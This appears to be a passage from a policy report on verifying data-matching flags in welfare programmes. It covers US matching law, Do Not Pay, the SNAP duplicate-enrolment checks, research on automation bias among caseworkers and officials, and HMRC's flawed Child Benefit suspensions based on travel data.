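Congress has exempted audits and investigations by inspectors general, fraud matches by the Department of Health and Human Services, many tax matches, and some matches with prison records. The Act does not cover comparisons with data an agency buys from a private company. It also defines an "individual" as a citizen or lawful permanent resident, which excludes other immigrants.

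An agency must follow its programme's own rules even when a match is exempt. USDA's inspector general could analyse Ohio's records without a matching agreement, but Ohio would still have to let a household respond before cutting its SNAP benefit.

Enforcement of the verification requirement is weak. A federal agency must stop supplying data if it has reason to believe that the recipient isn't verifying matches, but it relies on someone else to report the failure. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office found that agencies disagreed about which matches the Act covered, partly because OMB's guidance was unclear. OMB replied in 2017 that the guidance was sufficient. Ortiz found no central list of active matching programmes and little information about how often agencies run exempt ones.

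### Do Not Pay and the pressure for faster matching

Since 2025 the Trump administration has pushed agencies to share and match more data. Executive Order 14249, signed on 25 March 2025, requires agencies to make effective use of Do Not Pay. This Treasury system checks people and companies due a federal payment against databases that may show they are ineligible. The order also told the Treasury to waive, where the law allows, the written agreements agencies normally need before they exchange records for a match.

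These agreements are a burden. Each lasts at most 18 months and can be extended once by a year, and a new programme cannot start until at least 60 days after the agencies' boards approve it. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Waiver of Computer Matching Agreements for Do Not Pay* (2025) announced a waiver from 10 September 2025 to 10 September 2029 for matches that check eligibility through Do Not Pay before a payment or award, including matches by states that run federally funded programmes.

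The waiver leaves the duty to verify intact. *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (Vought, 2025), OMB memorandum M-25-32, requires agencies to independently verify match results, notify the person and offer a chance to contest the findings. Agencies must also train the officials involved every year and sign a shorter data-sharing agreement that sets out how they will verify matches.

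A full matching agreement must include any assessments of the records' accuracy, an estimate of the savings, and a right of access for the head of the Government Accountability Office. Vought's minimum terms for the shorter agreement include none of these. An agency may add them, but if it leaves out the accuracy assessments, it will have less to tell its officers about how often a source is wrong.

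The Department of Health and Human Services' *Privacy Act of 1974; Matching Program* (2026) shows the waiver in use. The department planned to check everyone who receives its grants against Do Not Pay, starting in the autumn of 2026. The system will report a "potentially matching record", and the office responsible for the grant will review it and decide whether to do anything more. The notice does not describe the review further, so whether it amounts to independent verification will depend on the department's data-sharing agreement and its staff.

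In March 2026 Trump created an anti-fraud task force under the vice president. FedScoop's *Trump anti-fraud order eyes stronger data-sharing on federal programs* reports that its tasks include more data sharing with states and law enforcement agencies, better eligibility checks, and controls that stop improper payments before they go out.

Checking flags before payment can spare people a later debt, but it can also encourage agencies to hold the money before they investigate. The 1988 Act forbids a suspension or final denial based on an unverified match. It does not mention delaying a first payment, which may or may not count as "other adverse action". An executive order cannot repeal the Act, but it can increase the number of matches each officer receives. If working hours stay the same, the officer has less time to verify each match, for example by telephoning an employer.

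### Eight questions before an adverse action

No American statute gives an officer a complete sequence of steps for verifying a flag. The sequence below combines the legal rules with lessons from what went wrong in Telangana, Australia and Michigan. Some steps are legal duties, and others are practical inferences.

| Question | What can settle it | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right person? | Name, birth date and number together, then an address or document | Synthesis, though the Act assumes it |
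| Is the source record accurate and current? | The date of the entry, and any later correction | Law for federal agencies; synthesis for states |
| Does a source that does not copy the first one agree? | Payroll records, a lease, a home visit | Law requires independent verification; the test for copying is synthesis |
| Does the fact cover the right period, and for what amount? | Figures for each week or month of the claim | Law, in the 1988 Act |
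| Does it matter under the benefit's rules? | The programme's rules on what counts | Law in SNAP, and partly in the Act's question about access |
| What does the claimant say? | A call, a letter or an interview | Law; the place in the order is synthesis |
| Is there separate evidence of intent? | A false statement, and proof that the person knew it was false | Law for a finding of SNAP fraud |
| Are the reasons recorded? | A note that another officer could follow | Law in SNAP |

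The accuracy question comes from the Privacy Act of 1974, which the 1988 Act amended. When a federal agency makes a decision about someone, its records must be accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair to that person. SNAP's rule on reasons requires the case file to include enough detail for a reviewer to judge whether the decision was reasonable and accurate, so an entry such as "match confirmed" would not be enough.

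The order saves work because the officer can record the reason and close the flag as soon as one answer shows the payment was right. Intent comes late because it matters only if the claimant was overpaid.

Whether an officer should ask the claimant before other sources is open to dispute. Federal agencies must, as far as practicable, collect information directly from the person it could count against. Calling an employer may also disclose that a worker claims benefits. These are good reasons to ask the claimant first when the question is simple and the claimant is easy to reach. It is better to start with another source when a letter might not reach the claimant and the agency would treat the lack of a reply as an answer.

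An officer cannot apply these questions to a risk score alone, because the Act refers to "specific information relating to an individual" and a score is not that kind of information. The officer must first find a particular fact that looks wrong. If a reasonable search finds none, the officer has nothing to verify and no basis for adverse action.

### When a second source repeats the first mistake

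Neither the Act nor SNAP's rules explain what makes a source independent. A practical test is to ask how the second source got the information, and whether a mistake in the first would also appear in the second.

Running a model again on the same data does not independently verify a flag, because the model will give the same score even if the data are wrong. A second model can also fail to verify the flag if it uses the same wage file.

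A matching record in a second database is often weaker evidence than it looks, because both records may come from the same source. Suppose a hospital clerk reports the wrong patient as dead, Social Security records the death, and a state pension fund and a health insurer copy the entry. An officer who checks all three files will find the same clerical error in each. A phone call to the person reported dead is better evidence than any of these files, provided the officer confirms who is speaking.

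Suppose 45 of 100 flags are right, and an independent source confirms 90% of the right flags and mistakenly confirms 5% of the wrong ones. On average, it confirms 40.5 right flags and 2.75 wrong ones, so a flag that passes the check is right about 94% of the time.

Rerunning the model confirms all 100, so a confirmed flag is still right only 45% of the time. Now suppose the second source simply copies the first in 80% of cases and is independent in the rest. It will confirm about 44.1 right flags and 44.6 wrong ones:

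44.1 ÷ (44.1 + 44.6) ≈ 50%.

The officer has done a second check, and the file contains two records that agree, but the flag is barely more reliable than before.

Whether a source is independent depends on the question. The warehouse reported Denise's quarterly wage total, so asking it to repeat the total would add little. Its payroll system also has the date of each payment, which the wage file lacks, so the officer can use it to check when the wages were paid. But if a stranger had used Denise's Social Security number to get the job, payroll would have the same wrong number. The officer would need other evidence of the worker's identity, such as the address or photograph in the personnel file.

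Physical checks, such as the field verification that India's Supreme Court ordered in Telangana, are useful because they do not depend on any register. But visits are intrusive, create a chance for bribery, and reveal little about last year's wages.

### A duplicate flag

Paul Reyes, another invented claimant, receives SNAP in Alabama. He moves to Georgia at the end of October and applies there in November. Georgia checks his application with the National Accuracy Clearinghouse, the new system for finding people enrolled in more than one state, and finds him on Alabama's list.

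A match in Georgia probably identifies the right person, because the clearinghouse reports one only when name, birth date and Social Security number all agree. USDA adopted this standard in its 2022 rule on interstate matching, after a five-state pilot in which virtually all such matches were valid. Matches on the Social Security number alone often resulted from typing errors. In *National Accuracy Clearinghouse (NAC)* (2026), the Georgia Division of Family and Children Services still tells staff to consider a mistyped number, a system error or identity theft.

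The record should also be current, since states must upload their lists every working day, but Alabama may have left Paul on its list by mistake. Checking the list again would not reveal the mistake, so the officer asks Alabama whether it issued a November payment and when Paul reported his move. A Georgia lease or utility bill is separate evidence of where he now lives.

The officer next checks which months each state paid for. If Alabama paid only through October, nobody has paid him twice. The older quarterly system could have flagged him anyway, because he was on Alabama's roll in October and Georgia's in November. If Alabama also paid for November, Georgia has found a real overlap of one month.

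Even a real overlap can be lawful. SNAP allows a resident of a shelter for battered women and children to belong to two households in the same month. The officer also has to keep Paul's case separate from his family's. In the pilot, 47% of people enrolled in two states belonged to households whose other members were not enrolled in both. If Paul left a wife and children in Alabama, they may still be entitled to their share.

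Paul says he called Alabama in October. If the state's call records confirm this, Alabama failed to close his case and he has committed no fraud. Making a false statement about residence to collect benefits in two states can bring a 10-year ban. USDA's rule requires evidence that the person did this knowingly. It quotes a statement made in Congress that, without such evidence, states should assume the overlap was unintentional.

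The consequences of a missing reply depend on who failed to respond. If Alabama does not respond within 10 days and Paul is otherwise eligible, Georgia must pay him. If Paul does not respond to Georgia's notice and staff cannot resolve the match another way, Georgia's manual tells them to deny the application. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Accuracy Clearinghouse* forbids any denial until the state has verified the information and given Paul notice and a chance to respond. Staff therefore have good reason to contact Alabama again before they treat a missing reply as an answer.

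The flags are still worth having. Before the pilot, between 0.09% and 0.17% of each state's recipients were also on another pilot state's roll. A year after matching began, the number of people on two states' rolls had fallen by 46%. The drop was 81% in two states and under 30% in two others. The evaluation attributed much of the difference to how well states had made the matches part of their routine work.

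### An income flag

Denise's income flag needs fewer steps, because only the dates are missing. The officer calls the payroll office and asks for the dates of her last shift and last payday, because benefit rules may count wages in the month a worker receives them. Both were in April, before her claim began. The officer logs the call and closes the flag without sending Denise a letter.

Suppose instead that payroll reports wages of $1,900 in April and a final $500 in May, which would support part of the claim. If Denise's benefit falls by 24 cents for each extra dollar of wages, she received $120 too much for May. An officer who spread the $2,400 evenly over the quarter would have assigned $800 each to May and June and demanded $384.

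The officer still has to ask what the $500 was for, since a refund of travel costs might not count as income. Denise explains that it was pay for unused holiday. She says she had not expected it and that it arrived two weeks after she applied. Payroll confirms the date and the reason. She may have had a duty to report the money when it came, but nothing shows that she lied on her application. The officer records a $120 overpayment for May, along with the payroll entry and Denise's explanation, and does not refer her for fraud.

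## How officers respond to flags in practice

The officer who telephoned Denise's payroll office had time to make the call and the authority to close the flag. Many laws and agency policies require a person to review a flag before anything happens to the claimant, on the assumption that the reviewer will notice when the flag is wrong. Researchers have tested that assumption on benefit caseworkers, civil servants, judges, doctors and members of the public. The results are mixed, and few of the people tested were officers deciding live benefit claims.

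### What a wrong suggestion does to a caseworker's answer

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the experiments closest to benefit work. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for SNAP and other programmes but don't decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP rules, such as whether an older client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, varying the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

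The suggestions raised average accuracy from 49% to 70%, but a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by 18 percentage points compared with no suggestion. The drop was largest on easy questions, where the control group got 75% right and caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion got only about 30% right.

A correct suggestion added only about 10 points on the easy questions, because most people knew the answer anyway. Suggestions on such questions would have to be right more than roughly 80% of the time to do more good than harm, though this estimate rests on only four easy questions. On hard questions, a correct suggestion added 45 points and a wrong one took away about 9, so even a chatbot that was often wrong would have helped. If flags work the same way, they are most useful where an officer knows little and most dangerous in easy cases that the officer would have decided correctly alone.

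The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. They spent no longer on each question than the control group, typically a little under 40 seconds. They also didn't always follow correct advice, and got 35% of the hard questions wrong even when the chatbot was always right.

More than a third of the participants failed a check on whether they were reading carefully. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because caseworkers also have competing demands on their attention in real life.

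### A null result from unemployment officers

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller trial in Colorado. Eight unemployment insurance officers reviewed old claims from people who had quit their jobs and wrote follow-up questions for the worker or the employer. In alternate weeks, they had an AI tool that suggested topics and drafted the questions. Six agency reviewers then compared the drafts without knowing which ones had been written with the tool.

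The reviewers showed no clear preference between drafts written with and without the tool. The tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet all eight officers rated it useful and half believed it saved time, so an agency that relied on a staff survey would probably have bought it.

The reviewers also compared the questions the officers wrote without AI to those the agency had originally sent on the same claims. They preferred the trial version 56% of the time and the original 26%. The agency had chosen the eight officers, so they may have been better than average, and they may have tried harder because they knew they were in a study. They also had no backlog to clear, and the trial software put the relevant records in one place. These better working conditions may have improved the questions more than the AI did.

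### Deference to computers and deference to stereotypes

Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in the Netherlands. They showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The 605 people in the first experiment were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result.

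This null result means only that people didn't defer to a computer more than they would have to an expert. They could still have deferred too much to both, and a claimant with a false flag is little better off if the officer would also have believed a colleague.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. This is selective adherence, the tendency to accept advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. An officer with this tendency would question some claimants' flags and accept others, so decisions could be unequal even if the flags were equally accurate for every group.

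Those two experiments used members of the public. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but also no selective adherence. They ran this version shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which they suggested had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between officials and the public.

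Expertise doesn't rule out automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because that figure is a share of the errors, we can't infer from it whether the clinicians made more or fewer errors with AI than without it.

An average over many cases can also hide differences between the effects of middling and extreme scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of child welfare workers discussing whether to intervene in a family. The workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. If benefit officers do the same, a score of 0.5 may have no effect while a score of 0.95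 influences how they see the whole case. This matters because agencies usually investigate the claimants with the highest scores.

### The argument that oversight can protect a bad system

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues against relying on human checks. Green collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely.

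Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify. Agencies adopt software because they think it predicts better than their staff, yet they ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

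Another part of the argument is that officials are more willing to adopt a system they would otherwise reject if they believe a person will catch its errors. They can then blame that person when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man on a plainly incorrect facial recognition match, for example, their chief blamed sloppy investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

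Green wants agencies to justify the system in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, instead of simply removing the human. An agency could use the software only after the justification had gone through public review and been approved.

There is evidence on the other side. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who screen reports of child abuse see a score that predicts whether the authorities will later remove the child from home. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Green acknowledges this result. The result probably depends on the other information staff had, which included the caller's account and the family's records. An officer who gets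 only a score has no way to notice a fault.

Research on judges also points away from automation bias. The review *Man and machine* (2026) describes the first randomised field trial of a risk tool in court, which had a sample of 1,891 and found no effect on the main outcomes. The review concludes that judges don't appear to treat such tools as a shortcut. Green could accept this, because the complaint about judges is that they override the tools badly. Judges are also not a good guide to how benefit officers behave, because judges decide in public and under their own names, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which that kind of accountability reduced automation bias.

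An imperfect check can still be worth having if the agency would have used the model anyway. In the earlier example, the model flagged 3,920 people with correct claims. Officers who caught only 30% of those mistakes would spare 1,176 people and act wrongly against 2,744. But if the agency would never have bought the model without the promise of a human check, that promise helped to cause all 2,744 wrong decisions. The strength of Green's argument therefore depends on whether the agency would have used the model without the check, which outsiders can seldom establish.

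### What turns a check into a formality

A conscientious officer can still have no real chance to find a mistake. Suppose an officer receives 40 flags in a seven-hour day, or one every ten and a half minutes. If reaching a payroll office and writing up the answer takes half an hour, the officer can verify 14 of them. The other 26 have to wait or be accepted on the match alone. If 45% of flags are right, about 14 of those 26 are false.

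*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase people's reliance on software. Shorey (2025) reports in *AI and Government Workers* that new tools can add to the workload of frontline staff. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), an online survey of public sector workers in several countries, raises the possibility that rising expectations use up the time AI saves. If a manager allows less time per case on the assumption that software has already checked it, the officer loses time needed to verify the software's output.

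In a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, found that the share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower when an algorithm assigned the work instead of a manager. Suggested completion dates raised the share by about 4 points. Deadlines could improve a welfare agency's figures in the same way, but officers can meet a deadline by checking less.

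Savings targets have the same effect. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, argues that an agency can easily count money saved and violations detected within a budget year, but not the harm it prevented. If an officer stops Denise's $410, the agency can report a saving that month, but if the officer spends half an hour proving that she was entitled to it, the agency can report only that the officer took longer.

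Some officers can't see the records behind a flag. If the screen shows only the result of a match and another department holds the wage file, an officer can't learn from the screen when Denise left the warehouse, however carefully they read it. Officers who don't know why the software raised the flag are worse off, like the Dutch officials who received high scores without reasons.

Officers may also have to justify their decisions only when they disagree with a flag, as in Telangana. In *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), a study with social service practitioners, one practitioner observed that anyone who departed from the tool's recommendation would leave a visible record. A manager can find out who overrode a flag if the claimant later turns out to have committed fraud, but nobody is likely to ask who agreed with a flag if an honest claimant gave up.

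### What an override rate can show

An override rate is the share of a system's recommendations that officers reject. For anomaly flags, it is the share that officers close without adverse action. Regulators and researchers use it to judge whether people are really checking the system's output. According to Green, European and British guidance warns that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often.

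A low rate is a reason to look further, but an accurate system would also produce a low rate. The table shows four hypothetical agencies with 100 flags each.

| Flags that are right | How officers check | Override rate | Correct claims they act against | Wrong claims they let go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Carefully | 53% | 5 | 3 |
| 45 | By guessing | 53% | 26 | 24 |
| 45 | Hardly at all | 5% | 50 | 0 |
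| 95 | Carefully | 5% | 0 | 0 |

Two of the agencies override 5% of flags, but one wrongly acts against 50 people and the other against nobody. A high override rate doesn't show that officers are investigating, since those who guess can override just as many flags. A target for overrides would be a mistake because officers could meet it by overriding correct flags. Green adds that if officers constantly need to override a system, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

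To interpret the override rate, an agency needs to know how many flags are false, and it can't learn that from the officers' own decisions. If it counts a flag as correct whenever an officer acts on it, the flags' measured precision is 100% minus the override rate, and the software would appear perfect if officers accepted every flag. DWP's figures for its advances model have this weakness.

A better method is to draw a random sample of decided flags and have other staff investigate each one thoroughly, using payroll records or similar evidence. In the agency with 45 correct flags and a 5% override rate, such a sample would show that more than half of the flags officers upheld were false. The sample should also include closed flags, because officers sometimes close flags that point to real overpayments.

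It also helps to check whether staff follow the system less often when its output gets worse. In Allegheny County, staff departed from the recommendations more often when the scores were wrong, which is good evidence that they were using their own judgment. The Los Angeles caseworkers reported following about 70% of suggestions, and their agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. An agreement rate measured in the first few months may also not last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of Kentucky judges who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back to their old habits.

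### Designs that give officers something to check

Agencies can change what the officer sees. Instead of "unreported employment", Denise's screen could show the two records side by side: a warehouse wage total for April to June with no dates, and an application from May that lists only the bakery. The officer would then see that the work dates are missing and know to ask the warehouse for them.

An experiment on reports of illegal online content gives some support to this idea. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compares conventional AI explanations, which justify the software's recommended answer, with "evaluative AI", which helps people weigh the evidence for and against possible answers. When the AI was wrong, people using the evaluative version chose the correct legal provision 28 percentage points more often. The size of the effect may not carry over to benefit decisions,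 but the result fits studies cited by Green in which explanations made people trust a recommendation more, even when it was wrong. Adding a fluent explanation to a risk score could therefore make officers' checks worse.

Another option is to have the officer judge the case before seeing the flag. Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved their use of algorithmic advice. In Chohlas-Wood's simulated SNAP process, a caseworker decides first, AI then looks for discrepancies, and a reviewer checks them.

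In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), even a wrong AI suggestion seemed to replace careful reasoning on tedious questions, which is a reason to hide the suggestion at first. But hiding it also carries a risk. On questions about long texts, people appeared to reject good suggestions because they had already formed a strong opinion. An officer who has decided that Denise's claim is fine may dismiss a wage match that would have shown otherwise.

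The method also fails if officers see only flagged cases, because they know that each case was flagged. The agency has to mix in unflagged cases, as DWP does with requests for advances, and ask a neutral question, such as "What were this household's wages in May?"

Agencies can also insert flags that they know to be false. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training with cases where the system is known to be wrong, but as a design principle rather than a trial finding. Automation bias can survive training, so these flags may be more useful for measuring how often officers miss errors. Officers who miss at least 10% of false flags have less than a 5% chance of catching 30 out of 30, so a perfect score is reasonable evidence that they miss fewer than 10%. This holds only if the test flags are as hard to spot as false flags in real cases and officers can't recognise them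 as tests. The agency should use invented or closed claims, so that no real claimant gets a letter or loses a payment because of the test.

If officers also had to give reasons for agreeing with a flag, disagreement would no longer carry an extra penalty. Green mentions existing rules that require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and calls for research into whether they help. Under a rule covering both choices, the officer who suspends Denise's payment could be required to name the source that confirmed her wages and the months it covered. If the officer can't fill in those fields, the software shouldn't issue the suspension. Research on accountability suggests that this would reduce automation bias, but officers short of time may paste in the same sentence for every claimant, so someone has to read a sample of the reasons.

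A second review works only if the reviewer examines the evidence afresh, which the reviewer who upheld Amato's averaged debt did not do. Suppose each officer misses half of all false flags. If a second officer independently examines every flag the first one upheld, 25% of false flags get past both. If the second officer accepts the first decision without checking in 80% of cases, 45% do.

A supervisor who approves only overrides can stop an officer from wrongly closing a flag, but will never see the flags the officer wrongly accepted. To protect claimants, an agency with few reviewers should have them review decisions that would stop a payment, and show them the payroll records before they see the first officer's conclusion.

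## What an early check costs and what it prevents

An agency with few reviewers has to decide whether to check a flag before or after the claimant loses money. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), which also pays Child Benefit, tried both within two years. It used travel records to look for parents who had moved abroad, first in a pilot and then on a much larger scale. Most of what is known about the results comes from the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

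### Passenger lists as evidence of residence

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families and cost £13.3 billion in 2024–25. It now pays £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each additional child. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but a parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16. If the family emigrates without reporting it, the payments can continue for years. HMRC estimated overpayments from all causes at £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending. Unreported moves abroad were one of the most common causes.

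Airlines send passengers' details to the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, before departure, so the data record planned journeys. Someone who cancels a holiday because a child is ill can still appear to have left the country. Britain doesn't collect border-control data on departures, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems don't hold its records of arrivals. The Home Office told HMRC that the travel data could not establish residence on their own and were only a starting point for further enquiries.

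### The 2024 pilot

HMRC gave the Home Office the details of 200,000 claimants chosen at random. The Home Office checked them against a year of flight data and sent back the details of 4,262 who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed 79 of them for simple reasons, such as the claimant having died or being a government employee posted abroad.

Experienced staff then looked up the remaining claimants in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. If someone had a continuing job in Britain during or after the supposed absence, the officer dropped the case and the family's payments continued. The check takes some judgement, because PAYE also contains occupational pensions, which people can draw anywhere, and a company director's pay is weak evidence of living in Britain. It can't clear self-employed people, because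 PAYE doesn't cover them.

The PAYE check removed 527 people, or 12% of the original matches. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656, suspended their payments immediately and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It found 61% of these people ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries. That was a good result for a data match, but 1,411 eligible families lost their payments for a time. The PAYE check was not enough to justify suspending everyone's payments.

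HMRC initially said the pilot, which had a team of 15 investigators, removed 2,600 people and stopped £17 million in wrong payments, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. The National Audit Office later put the figures at 2,245 people and about £15 million.

### What HMRC changed before the rollout

HMRC had planned to expand the work with staff from the tax credits system, who were used to compliance cases, but their transfer was delayed, so HMRC used temporary staff instead. At a workshop in May 2025, operational and policy staff decided that the PAYE check was too complicated for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the process. HMRC would now stop a family's payments before checking its payroll record, even when the family had an obvious British one.

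The same workshop changed the form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Some people who move there keep their right to Child Benefit under Britain's withdrawal agreement with the EU, and HMRC wanted enough information to identify them. The new letter had 73 questions, up from 14 in the pilot, and was 14 pages long. HMRC did not test it on anyone before sending it to everyone who had flown to those countries, including British citizens back from a holiday.

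The third change, which nobody had planned, was that the Home Office's matching covered possible absences over the previous five years instead of 12 months. HMRC did not notice until after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants who matched had stayed about the same.

No senior official was in charge of the whole exercise, and HMRC's internal auditors later found that nobody had formally assessed the risks of these decisions. The government board that had approved the data sharing did not know about the decisions, and its rules did not require HMRC to report changes made after the pilot.

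HMRC opened 219 enquiries in the first week and 5,240 in the week beginning 20 October. By then it had suspended payments to most of a group that eventually reached 23,794 claimants. The group included people who had cancelled trips and people who had flown out and come home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel. Some of the children had not been born at the time of the supposed absence.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not automated the suspensions and that a member of staff had made each one. As in the Michigan cases based on averaged wages, the staff member had no better evidence than the software.

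By mid-October HMRC could see that something was wrong, because more and more claimants were phoning and MPs were raising cases. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. It also taught the temporary staff a simplified PAYE check, which led to 5,327 payments being reinstated automatically by mid-November. Other claimants could confirm by phone that they lived in Britain, without sending documents, and everyone got four more weeks to reply.

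### Why the share of ineligible claimants fell

The National Audit Office compared the two stages by counting every match that HMRC investigated, whether the PAYE check came first or last.

| Outcome by April 2026 | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible in another way | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
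| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Total | 4,183 | 23,794 |

The fall in the ineligible share from 54% to 38% must have causes besides the missing upfront check, because both percentages include the people whom the PAYE check cleared. The missing upfront check does explain why 5,327 families with British payroll records lost their payments before anyone looked at those records.

The five-year window is a likely reason the PAYE check cleared 22% of people in the rollout, compared with 13% in the pilot. A mother who spent the winter of 2021 abroad and has worked in Leeds ever since could appear in the rollout's matches but not in the pilot's. However, HMRC also said that the simplified check was less rigorous than the original and tended to favour the claimant, which would also raise the share of people cleared. The published figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

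HMRC attributes the gap to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone. This probably let some ineligible people through, in which case the true share was above 38%. It may also have helped eligible people who couldn't gather bank statements, travel bookings and a doctor's letter in time. The pilot may have counted such people as ineligible, so part of the gap may be due to the pilot's figure being too high.

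The claimants "confirmed" as ineligible in both stages include people whose payments HMRC ended when they didn't reply. In January 2026 HMRC told MPs about some 5,600 claimants who had not responded to letters, calls or other contacts and whom it deemed to have left the country, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. Over the next two months the number of ineligible claimants rose from about 1,000 to 9,600.

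Many of these people had probably left, but others may have missed the letters, as Deanna Amato did in Australia. HMRC has not published how many of the people it classed as ineligible never replied. Between March and July 2026, the number classed as ineligible fell by about 300, as claimants asked HMRC to reconsider their cases and some supplied more evidence.

### How many families lost payments by mistake

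Officials have published several totals for the eligible families caught up in the rollout, and the largest came out before the smallest.

| Figure | Date it describes | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 14,994 | End of November 2025 | Confirmed eligible, before correction |
| 17,048 | End of December 2025 | Payments resumed, before correction |
| 13,700 | End of February 2026 | Confirmed eligible, after correction |
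| 14,156 | April 2026 | Confirmed eligible or cleared by the PAYE check |
| "Over 8000" | Press notice, June 2026 | Apparently leaves out those cleared by the PAYE check |
| 14,400 | 27 July 2026 | Confirmed eligible, including after reconsideration |

A Treasury minister gave Parliament the first figure (Tomlinson, 2025, *Child Benefit*), and HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, gave the second to the Treasury Committee, the MPs who oversee HMRC. Both figures were too high. HMRC's statisticians later found that they included cases staff had assessed but never opened as enquiries, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of Marks's letter that March.

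Marks (2026) sent a further letter in September with corrected monthly figures. By the end of December, HMRC had confirmed 12,800 people as eligible, about 4,200 fewer than it had told MPs, and 10,000 enquiries were still open, not the 5,600 it had reported. In effect, HMRC had reported more than 4,000 unresolved cases as resolved in the claimant's favour.

The National Audit Office's press notice refers to "over 8000 genuine, eligible claimants" whose payments HMRC had suspended without warning. That figure probably comes from the 8,829 people in the main report whom HMRC confirmed as eligible by means other than PAYE. It would leave out the 5,327 people cleared by PAYE, who also lost their payments because HMRC ran that check after the suspension during the rollout. The same notice puts the share confirmed as eligible at 59% of 23,794, or about 14,000 people.

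The best current figure is 14,400, and it will hardly change because only about 100 enquiries remained open in July. Six in ten of the families whose money HMRC stopped were entitled to it.

The interim percentages were even more misleading than the totals. On the corrected figures, only 8% of the cases closed by the end of December involved an ineligible claimant, but the share had risen to 41% by the end of February. Families who could prove their case answered quickly, while HMRC had to wait for deadlines to pass before it could close the others. Anyone who judges flags by the first cases to close will tend to underestimate how many were right.

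In January 2026 a minister told MPs that HMRC had opened 346 enquiries in Northern Ireland (Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*), a figure later corrected to 826. Of those 826 claimants, 744 (90%) were eligible. Many people in Northern Ireland fly out from one side of the Irish border and return on the other, and British flight data does not show their return if they land in Dublin and drive home. HMRC knew about this gap before it opened the enquiries.

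### The redesign of March 2026

HMRC resumed enquiries in March 2026, at first opening only 50 a week, with a separate team checking how staff handled every case. Staff now check PAYE records before they contact anyone. They also drop cases where the child was born after the absence, or where someone in Northern Ireland had travelled to Ireland. The Home Office has added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys to the flight data, so fewer people who came home by another route appear to be still abroad.

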